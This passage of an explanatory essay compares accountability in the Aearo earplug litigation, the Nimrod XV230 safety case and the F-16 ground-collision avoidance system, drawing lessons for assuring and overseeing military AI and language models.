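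The plaintiffs had also sued over the lack of warnings. According to two Aearo employees, Ohlin had told the company to leave instructions out of its bulk boxes because Army audiologists would train soldiers in person. Rodgers saw this as a request about packaging. It did not stop Aearo from printing a warning on the outside of the box or show that Ohlin had considered what a warning should say.

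Rodgers did not decide whether Aearo had met the defense's third condition by telling the Army about the dangers it knew of. The defense failed either way, because the company had not met the first condition.

### A suggestion and a specification

Ohlin's emails described what the plug had to fit. A specification would have set the length of the stem or the position of the flanges precisely enough for an inspector to check the product against it. Aearo could have met his needs in several ways, such as with flanges of a different size, and it chose one without consulting him.

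A specification also binds the supplier. When Ohlin called the helmet problem a show stopper, he meant that the Army would not buy the plug as it was. Aearo could refuse and lose the sale, but that may not have been much of a choice commercially, since a company told this by its most important customer will usually comply. The pressure explains why Aearo made the plug shorter, but not why it put the shorter plug on sale before checking that it still sealed people's ears.

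Rodgers added in a footnote that perhaps the Army should have examined the design before buying the plug in bulk, but that its failure to do so was no reason to protect the company. On this approach, the supplier may have to pay all the damages even when both parties were careless.

If an officer told a developer that nobody would use its language model unless it refused fewer requests, then on Rodgers's reasoning the developer would be responsible for the side effects of whichever fix it chose. Her point about contracts would help an injured person less, because the Pentagon's 2025 agreements do pay companies to develop prototypes.

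### Trials and settlements

3M's first payment went to the government and Moldex, which had sued under the False Claims Act. The act lets a private party sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what is recovered. The government joined the suit, alleging that 3M and Aearo knew the plug was too short and could loosen but did not tell the military. In July 2018, 3M agreed to pay $9.1 million, of which Moldex received $1,911,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *3M Company Agrees to Pay $9.1 Million to Resolve Allegations*. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

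The injury suits followed, and the federal courts sent them to Rodgers for joint handling. BrownGreer's *Data Day* (2023), on the court's website, shows 382,474 plaintiffs by February 2023, including 147,876 who had dropped out or had their claims closed.

Juries heard 16 test trials involving 19 plaintiffs. According to Aearo Technologies, the companies won six outright. They lost the other ten, with awards totaling $265 million according to Green Matters' *3M earplug lawsuit update* (2023), which draws on press reports. Aearo complained that awards had risen within about a year from $2.45 million for one plaintiff to $77.5 million for another with a nearly identical injury.

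These verdicts are a poor guide to how a jury would divide responsibility between an army and a company. Losing the government contractor defense did not automatically stop 3M from blaming the government. In February 2021, Rodgers let 3M keep its "government fault" defenses in an *In re* order for a plaintiff named Keefer (2021), but threw some of them out in *Hacker v. 3M Company et al* (2021). But at trial she excluded much of the evidence about the military's part in the design and reminded jurors that the military had not designed the plug, and 3M objected strongly.

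Jurors in some trials also saw a weak piece of evidence against the company, a 2019 letter in which an Air Force colonel wrote that the plugs "were found to be defective". The plaintiffs' lawyers presented the letter as the result of an Air Force investigation. By the company's account, the colonel testified that his only basis was a press release about the 2018 settlement, which included no finding that the plugs were defective.

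Aearo filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, partly to move the claims out of Rodgers's court, but the attempt failed. On 29 August 2023, 3M (2023) announced that it would pay $6.0 billion by 2029, with $5.0 billion in cash and the rest in shares. Reuters' *3M agrees to pay $6 billion in earplug lawsuit settlement* (2023) put the number of lawsuits at nearly 260,000, or about $23,000 per lawsuit. 3M did not admit liability. By the end of 2023, it had paid $250 million to claimants who wanted their money quickly, and the court had dismissed more than 22,000 claims, according to 3M's *Combat Arms Earplugs Settlement Implementation Reaches Next Milestone* (2023).

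The size of the settlement does not show how dangerous the plug was, because even a company confident in its product might settle rather than face thousands of trials with such unpredictable awards. Aearo Technologies calculated that, in a sample of several hundred claims, more than 85 percent of the plaintiffs had normal hearing after they stopped using the plug, though this is the company's own analysis.

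### What the documents proved

The courts had to rely on documents partly because the main witness, Ohlin, was dead. He left the Army in 2007 to work for the company and died in June 2013, before the Flange Report became public. The company also wanted to question an Army officer, Lt. Col. Theresa Schulz, about the military's role in the design. Legal Newsline's *MDL judge rules against 3M's wishes in ear plug litigation* reports that a judge blocked this at the government's request. The government argued that Schulz knew little and that her evidence no longer mattered after Rodgers's ruling.

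| Document | What it proved | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Berger's meeting notes, December 1997 | Ohlin preferred the two-ended plug to the alternatives | Whether the Army ever saw or agreed with the notes |
| Emails between Myers and Ohlin, April 1999 | Ohlin had three complaints, and Myers offered to shorten the plug | What Ohlin had told Aearo before the first email |
| Aearo's drawing, 27 April 1999 | Aearo set the new length | Whether anyone considered how it would fit larger ears |
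| Ohlin's request for a military stock number, 1999 | Ohlin wanted the military to adopt a plug that matched the samples | How he had checked the samples |
| Flange Report, July 2000 | Aearo's researchers knew about the fitting problem | Whether anyone told Ohlin about it in person |
| Purchase description, 2006 | The military described the plug it was buying only in general terms | Who had chosen the dimensions seven years earlier |
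| Army fact sheet | The Army knew that folding helped in very large ear canals | Whether it knew that the plug could loosen unnoticed |

Ohlin's request for a stock number provides some support for each side. He wrote that the military should adopt a plug "configured to the specifications of the enclosed production samples", which the company quotes as a sign of approval. But he also listed the American military's contributions to the design as recommending the UltraFit, choosing the colours and testing the filter against blasts, and did not mention the plug's length.

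A one-page record from April 1999 could have settled much of the argument. It would have shown that the plug was too long for the case and the helmet, who proposed shortening it, and which alternatives the two sides had considered. A larger case, for example, would have solved only one of Ohlin's three problems. The page would have had a space for test results on the shorter version, which Ohlin and Myers would have had to leave blank. If they had signed it with that space blank, nobody could later have claimed that the Army knowingly accepted a looser fit, or that Aearo had found the defect and hidden it when it made the change.

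That page would not have given the company a design contract and could not have shown whether the plug damaged any particular soldier's hearing. It also would not have covered the decision that harmed the company most, which came more than a year later. Aearo's researchers had described the fitting problem in a report by July 2000, but the company kept selling the plug without sending the report to the Army. Rodgers's ruling does not identify who made that decision or show whether anyone at Aearo ever discussed it.

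## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that three organizations signed off

Unlike Aearo, which never sent the Army its report on the earplug, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, sent reports to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The ministry didn't read them carefully. The manufacturer, the ministry and an outside adviser all approved the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight because of a hazard that the manufacturer had listed but nobody had properly assessed.

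### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand province. Within 90 seconds of refuelling from a tanker, the crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, and a camera operator soon reported flames behind the starboard engines. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, said that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because they could not reach that part of the fuselage and it had no automatic fire suppression.

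An RAF Board of Inquiry spent seven months investigating the cause of the crash. Enemy forces nearby had cut short the search of the site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the board relied on photographs and recording equipment. It concluded that fuel had probably collected in a bay next to one of the tanks, where a duct ignited it. According to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The duct ran through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes.

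The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he agreed with the board about the duct. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source. A coroner disagreed about the fuel's source, but this matters little for the safety case, because a duct at 400 degrees is dangerous near any fuel.

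The danger had built up over decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace, which later became part of BAE Systems, added to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The last change gave fuel a new way to escape near a duct that was by then twenty years old. Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s had caused little alarm. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

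### Three organisations and their tasks

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the ministry's Nimrod project team and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, produced the one for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. The table draws on the review's executive summary, which a training firm has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

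| Organisation | Its task | What Haddon-Cave found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards in the first two phases | It rushed the work, left many hazards unassessed and gave the impression that it had finished |
| The ministry's project team | Manage and check BAE's work, then decide what to do about the remaining hazards in the third phase | It put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully and approved the work |
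| QinetiQ | Advise the project team independently | It never clarified its role, and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

At handover, BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30 percent "Unclassified" (not assigned a level of risk). The hot-air duct, hazard H73, was in both groups, so the two percentages should not be added together.

For many of the open hazards, BAE recommended only that somebody do "further work". A company can reasonably hand over an unfinished assessment if everyone knows it is unfinished. But Haddon-Cave concluded that at the 2004 handover meetings, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much they had left undone.

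The project team then had to decide on the outstanding hazards itself. It classed H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. The team's leader, George Baber, later told an inquest that a mistake in the hazard assessment had caused the team to miss the risk. A BBC report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* quotes him on an August 2004 meeting where participants categorised the hazards. He said that with hindsight nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly.

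### Why three signatures added so little

Each organisation had a reason to think somebody else had dealt with the duct. BAE had passed its open hazards to a customer that was supposed to resolve them. The project team had a report from BAE, which knew the aircraft best, and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, raised no objection. QinetiQ's representative was poorly briefed for the crucial meeting and heard the same reassuring account there as the project team. The Nimrod had also flown for over 30 years, so people in all three organisations assumed it was "safe anyway" and the safety case was mostly paperwork.

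Suppose each organisation, working alone, would miss a serious hazard one time in five. If all three examined the aircraft separately, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would all miss the same hazard only once in 125 times. If two of them accepted BAE's conclusion without checking it, all three would miss the hazard one time in five, as often as BAE alone. The real probabilities are unknown, but this is roughly how the extra signatures on the Nimrod safety case made people more confident in it without adding evidence.

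Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that Haddon-Cave described the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which staff searched for old design documents and did little fresh analysis. Those documents were unlikely to reveal that the aircraft was unsafe, because the people who wrote them thought it was safe.

Haddon-Cave blamed both the organisations and individuals within them. He gave BAE and the project team "substantial responsibility" and QinetiQ "a share". He held three managers at BAE, three members of the project team and two QinetiQ employees primarily responsible for their organisations' failures. Unlike the judge in the Navy divers' case, he did not turn these judgements into percentages. His review had no damages to divide, so he could describe what each party should have done without working out how much each should pay.

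### The people above the project team

Part of the responsibility lay with people who never worked on the safety case. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported military equipment in service had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry reorganised repeatedly while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased its workload. The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and weakened its airworthiness audits. Inspectors had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources threatened the safety of the old Nimrods, but their warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

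The ministry did have named people who answered for airworthiness. Senior officers delegated authority through formal letters, and Baber was in this chain. But the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him, and he told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not excuse them. He also criticised two successive heads of the support organisation for the cuts and the distraction they caused.

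These findings are a warning about any system that relies on a named individual, because that person also needs enough time and expertise to examine the evidence, and a superior who will listen when something looks wrong. Baber's job, which one officer called "awesome", included keeping the fleet flying past its planned retirement, supporting two wars and delivering savings. He was formally responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, but his superiors were judging him largely on other things.

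### How the ministry and the companies responded

When the review came out in October 2009, the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again for the mistakes, WiredGov reported. He accepted that the ministry had "failed in our duty" in key areas.

The companies conceded less. In its first statement, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report and promised to learn from it.

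BAE had a point about the cause, since most of the wreckage was gone and the experts disagreed about the fuel. But its statement doesn't address the charge that it misled its customer about unfinished work, a charge that would stand even if XV230 had landed safely. Haddon-Cave had already found BAE uncooperative on this point. He called it "a company in denial" throughout his review, according to a press report stored by News Sniffer as *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*.

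### Duty holders and a separate regulator

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. He wanted the ministry to write its own safety cases instead of routinely giving the job to industry, and to keep them short enough for people to read. He also wanted them renamed "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers rather than try to prove that the aircraft was safe. When the ministry did use contractors, it had to remain an "intelligent customer" that understood the work well enough to question it.

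The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to set the rules for military flying and check that people followed them. The authority is part of the ministry, so it isn't independent of the government, but it doesn't buy the aircraft or fly them on operations. Its staff can therefore question a safety case without endangering their own budget or mission. The authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod to illustrate common pitfalls. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the accident to the nuclear industry's trade association, and the nuclear regulator's guide for inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*, has an appendix on it.

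The new rules also made named commanders, called duty holders, personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. The three levels of duty holder are usually the commander of an air station, the commander of a larger group of forces and the head of the service. Duty holders must make sure that each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the money and effort needed to reduce it further would far outweigh the benefit. If they can't, they must refer the risk upwards or stop the flying.

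Under this system, engineers in a project team still assess the aircraft and manufacturers supply most of the evidence, but neither can accept the risk on behalf of the crew. The commander who accepts it knows the crew personally and may have to explain a death to their families, and so has a stronger reason to ask questions than a project manager with a savings target.

Even so, a station commander who received a summary listing H73 as "Tolerable" might simply have signed it. The arrangement would have helped only if the commander had asked for the evidence behind that rating, of which the project team could have produced very little. For this reason, Haddon-Cave recommended a "questioning culture" in which people routinely ask colleagues to explain and prove their claims, though this is much harder to require by regulation than a signature.

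### Who carries the risk of military AI in Britain

Britain's policy on military AI borrows part of this approach. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, or JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so version 1.1, dated November 2024, was due for review by November 2026. Part 1 contains the mandatory rules. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page made with the ministry's research laboratory, Part 2 contains guidance, including a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, and is not public.

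The main new role is the Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed one to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) describe what seems to be the same post under an earlier title, "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer". The new title drops "accountable" and uses "responsible" to describe the AI, not the officer, though the ministry may only have wanted a shorter title.

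A duty holder answers for the risk to life from particular aircraft, while a Responsible AI Senior Officer oversees AI projects across a whole organisation. JSP 936 tells organisations to adapt their existing arrangements and avoid unnecessary duplicates, so if an aircraft used AI to choose its route, its duty holder would presumably still answer for a crash. The senior officer would be concerned with whether the project had followed the AI policy. Each organisation also nominates a third person, who must make sure that staff have suitable training and experience.

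Dividing the work this way is sensible, because a station commander can't be expected to be an expert in machine learning. But it could reproduce the Nimrod's problem. The duty holder may assume that the senior officer has examined the model, while the senior officer has checked only that the project team completed an ethical risk assessment. To avoid this, each would need to know which evidence the other had examined.

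Suppliers have a less direct role. JSP 936 calls delivering safe and responsible AI "a shared endeavour between MOD and its suppliers" and says the ministry "needs assurance" that commercial technology is safe and reliable. But the ministry wrote the policy for its own staff, and the entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), also describes it as applying mainly to government. A project team that wants test results or warnings from a developer would be wise to require them in the contract.

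The ministry has prepared templates for some of this evidence. One is for a model card, a short document that normally describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. Others are sets of questions for people checking an AI system. A model card could give a duty holder an early warning, for example by stating that the developer had not tested the model on maintenance questions after editing it to refuse less. But that gap would be equivalent to an "Open" hazard, and the card would be of little use if the project team filed it and told the commander only that the supplier had provided all the required documents.

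The policy's cover note calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells organisations that can't yet meet them to understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is a realistic way to introduce a demanding policy while many of the tools for carrying it out are still being developed. But it can also let a large organisation accumulate unmet requirements, particularly if nobody sets a date for meeting them. A 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by Pulse Augur, examines the practical difficulties of putting the directive into effect.

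### When the system changes after someone accepts the risk

Manufacturers made three important changes to the Nimrod's design in twenty years, and the ministry still lost track of how the changes interacted. A language model may change several times in a year. JSP 936 recognises that choices at any point in a system's life can affect whether it complies, so a single approval at the start would not be enough.

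Suppose an air station uses a model to sort reports of aircraft faults by urgency. In January the station commander accepts that the model will sometimes put a minor fault too low on the list. In March the developer supplies a new version that is better overall but tends to misjudge reports of small fuel leaks. In April an administrator in another part of the ministry shortens the model's system instructions and removes a line about leaks. Neither change seems important to the person who makes it. The commander is still the named owner of the risk, but accepted it for the system as it was in January.

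It would be more practical to agree in advance which changes need the commander's attention than to require approval for every change, because with frequent updates the commander would soon be approving them without scrutiny. The ministry could, for instance, test each new version of the model on 200 old fault reports that engineers know were urgent. If the model ranked more than two of them too low, the new version would have to wait for the commander's decision. This test would catch the problem with fuel leaks only if enough of the 200 reports were about leaks, so engineers would have to add examples as they learned how the model fails.

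Someone other than the developer should also see the test results for each new version. BAE was the natural choice to assess the Nimrod because it knew more about the aircraft than its customer did, but that knowledge made it easy to present unfinished work as complete. An AI developer has a similar advantage and may have to defend its assessment again every few weeks.

The single-owner arrangement works less well when several organisations share one AI system. A change the navy wants for planning supplies may make the system worse at sorting aircraft faults. Each service's Responsible AI Senior Officer could examine how that service uses the system and find nothing wrong with the request. Somebody would also have to answer for the shared system, with the authority to delay a release and a duty to tell every affected commander what had changed.

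## Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16: a trade-off written down in advance

The organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case approved it without making clear which hazards anyone had dealt with. By contrast, the developers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system ranked its three goals in writing, with preventing crashes last.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it together, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). It is meant to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft, such as when the pilot has passed out in a hard turn or mistaken a dive for level flight at night. DVIDS attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent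 of F-16 pilot deaths to such collisions.

### How the system decides to act

Auto GCAS needs no extra sensors because it combines the aircraft's navigation data with a digital map of terrain heights. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a set of slides by the project's manager at NASA, describes the steps. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. It also scans the map ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance to build a simple side view of the terrain. When the predicted path would only just clear that terrain, the flight controls begin the recovery.

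The pilot usually gets some notice from two chevrons on the head-up display, which move toward each other as a collision becomes likely. Airforce Technology reports that the pilot can stop a recovery at any time. The pilot can also switch the whole system off.

### Why preventing crashes comes last

Skoog's slides list the design criteria "in order of priority":

1. Do no harm. The system may act only if there is reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse.
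2. Do not impede the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

A safety system that can take over the controls can also cause a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such systems, gives the example of a navigation failure that leads Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own data and equipment for faults.

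The rule against impeding the mission came from experience with older systems that only warned the pilot. They gave so many unnecessary warnings that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998, *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*). An unnecessary takeover, which engineers call a nuisance, is worse than an unnecessary warning because it could spoil an attack or pull the aircraft out of formation.

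Pilots annoyed by unnecessary activations can switch the system off, and then it prevents no crashes. The designers aimed to prevent 98 percent of the ground collisions in the historical record. If an earlier trigger raised this to 99 percent but led one pilot in ten to turn the system off, protection across the fleet would fall to about 89 percent. The true numbers are unknown, but the example shows how ranking collision avoidance last could save more pilots than ranking it first.

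Taken literally, the ranking would produce a useless system, since a system that never acts can neither cause harm nor interfere. The engineers avoided this by defining how much interference was acceptable. Once a recovery met that limit, preventing the collision could become the priority.

### Setting the trigger

Auto GCAS decides when to act from the time left before even the hardest recovery would fail, whereas earlier systems used height above the ground. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots loses about 420 feet every second, so a recovery that starts 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment clears flat ground by a little over 600 feet. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, starting 1.5 seconds early gives a clearance of only about 110 feet. A fixed margin of 600 feet would suit the steep dive but interrupt a lot of ordinary low flying.

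The figure of 1.5 seconds came from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a hard recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated the timing and their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

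In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) call this window the "nuisance budget". The margins for all the system's errors have to fit inside it. If the map shows a ridge 50 feet too low, or the aircraft rolls level more slowly than the software predicted, a safe recovery has to start earlier. The engineers couldn't add a generous margin for each possible error, because together the margins might exceed 1.5 seconds. One purpose of the flight tests was therefore to measure how much error came from the navigation data, the terrain map and the autopilot.

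The tests also had to keep the crew alive. Under the plan in Skoog's slides, the team simulated every run first and began flying with at least four seconds to spare. It then reduced that margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew reached its comfort threshold. Staff in a control room monitored the aircraft's height, speed and angle and could call off a run. The plan covered vertical dives, inverted flight and speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, over smooth ground and mountains. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010), this phase ended with the 103rd flight.

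By then the developers had a long record to draw on. Over 22 years, an earlier test F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. The system also saved the test aircraft in 1995.

A single safety buffer could not suit every mission, so pilots can choose between two settings. The normal setting uses larger buffers. The other uses smaller ones for very low flying, which give less protection but cause fewer nuisance activations. A pilot who chooses it accepts a residual risk within limits that engineers have already defined.

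Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and found that avoiding false alarms did most to win their trust. In separate research on the system, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. These are the views of a few specialists, several of whom may have felt some loyalty to a project they had worked on. Skoog also co-authored the interview study. Ordinary squadron pilots might be more suspicious of the system, or too trusting. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly more aggressively, believing Auto GCAS would always save them, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go.

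### The record since 2014

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack. Many later saves involved pilots who could not have responded to a warning. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two who lost consciousness over a Nevada range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

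Counts of saves differ, partly because they cover different periods and aircraft. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives eight pilots and seven aircraft up to 2019, and cites a forecast of nine pilots and 11 F-16s over the fleet's remaining life. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, so the system has already matched or passed that forecast. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest count, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

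This is an impressive record, but a count of saves cannot confirm the 98 percent target. That would also require knowing how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway, and why. A crash with the system switched off might be evidence of a problem with nuisance activations, while a crash with it working normally would be one of the 2 percent that the designers expected it to miss.

The long development also left aircraft flying without the system's protection. Skoog's slides from 2009 list seven crashes and five deaths since the project began that the system could have prevented. The ranking justified careful testing but didn't specify when the engineers should stop testing and field the system.

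### A learned pilot inside fixed limits

Engineers wrote the rules that Auto GCAS follows and can inspect them, but a machine-learned pilot is much harder to examine. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has been flying machine-learned pilots on the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, as part of the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. AI agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022. By September 2023, one was flying it in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

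Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, although the changes may have come in a few large batches. Breaking Defense reported that the team could revise an agent, reload it and fly again within hours. A line count is a crude measure of risk, since one changed line can matter more than a thousand others.

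One of the companies involved, Shield AI, calls its method "fly-fix-fly". Its *Autonomy for the World* explains that engineers revised the company's agents between flights after talking to the test pilots. For example, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the target, which the engineers built into its training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

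Shield AI's agents had to pass tests in simulation and then on aircraft hardware before each supervised stage of flying, whereas Aearo had begun selling its shortened earplug before measuring how well it worked. Shield AI expected its agents to win more than 90 percent of the simulated fights they started from an attacking position and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those they started on the defensive. These targets measured only fighting skill, so an agent could meet them and still fly dangerously.

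The main protection lay outside the learned software. A set of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits on how the aircraft flies. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the X-62A's computers in 2022 but did not change the trips. "We left those alone, which is hugely important," the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current. He said every test flight had therefore been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

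The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. This is reassuring about the agents, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips activated. Shield AI lists two more limits for these fights, a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft, but doesn't say whether software or the pilots enforced them.

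It is less clear who approved each software change. Kohler names 11 organisations that took part in ACE, including five companies, but not the person or office that approved new versions for flight. The Test Pilot School's research division has overall responsibility for managing the X-62A programme, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, so it may have made those decisions. The Air Force probably has internal records of the approvals. The published accounts identify who suggested the rule about closing speed and who programmed it, but not who decided that the revised agent was safe to fly.

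The fixed limits made this gap less dangerous. Whoever approved a new agent did not have to predict everything it might do, because the trips would disconnect it if it flew the aircraft towards a limit. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the aircraft could safely test "very low-maturity" software that might perform poorly. That is a good argument for experiments on this aircraft, but it would not apply to a combat drone without the same trips or a safety pilot.

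### Newer agents and adjustable limits

The X-62A has since taken on harder tasks. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not yet use real sensors. In April 2026, in the HAVE HEAT test programme, an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. The company does not give the number of attempts, so the figure is not a success rate. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the aircraft has also flown missile-evasion software, again with test pilots on board who can disconnect it.

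A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested new safety rules. According to the Air Force release *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire, 2026), the rules stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. These limits are more flexible than the old safety trips, but if users can change them before each flight, investigators will need to know who set them and why.

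Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a more gradual kind of limit, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. A safety trip or Auto GCAS takes over completely, whereas their system mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from danger:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* measures how much room the aircraft has before the backup manoeuvre could no longer keep it within its limits, and reaches zero at the last safe moment. The engineers choose β. When *h* is 1, the backup supplies about 37 percent of the command if β is 1, and about 5 percent if β is 3. A higher β therefore leaves the pilot in control for longer but makes the takeover more abrupt.

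This is the Auto GCAS trade-off expressed as a single number. In theory the aircraft stays safe whichever value the engineers choose, but a later takeover leaves less room for errors in the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests over five flights. In one test, a pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. In another, the force on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands. Whether that test counts as a success depends on the tolerance the testers had agreed. A human pilot flew in every test, so the results do not show how well the system would restrain an AI agent that had learned to fly close to its limits.

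### What made decisions traceable, and what a language model lacks

If an F-16 fitted with Auto GCAS hit a hillside, investigators could calculate the last moment when a recovery would have worked and compare it with what the system did. If the pilot had switched the system off, they could ask whether earlier nuisance activations were the reason. If the map had been wrong, they could trace the error to the people who supplied or checked it. If everything had worked as designed but 1.5 seconds was too little, they could review the pilots' study and the flight tests behind that figure.

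The shared ranking shows that the designers put pilots' freedom to fly the mission ahead of some additional protection, so nobody could later present a late trigger as one company's attempt to please its customer. Such evidence might also support a government contractor defense, since it shows officials weighing safety against combat effectiveness.

Some people also stayed with the work for years. Skoog co-wrote the 1998 paper on nuisances, managed the flight tests a decade later and helped to write the 2015 study of pilots' trust. The squadron that tested Auto GCAS still tests fixes to it, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Such people can explain why a number was chosen, but relying on their memories is risky, as the death of the Army's main witness in the earplug case showed.

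A government and a developer could write a ranking for a general-purpose language model and keep a team together for years. Agreeing on the ranking may be the harder part, because the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether the military's freedom to use Claude should come before the company's two prohibitions. A model that does many jobs may also need several rankings, because a wrong refusal is a minor annoyance when someone is drafting a training plan but could lead to deaths when a medic asks about a drug.

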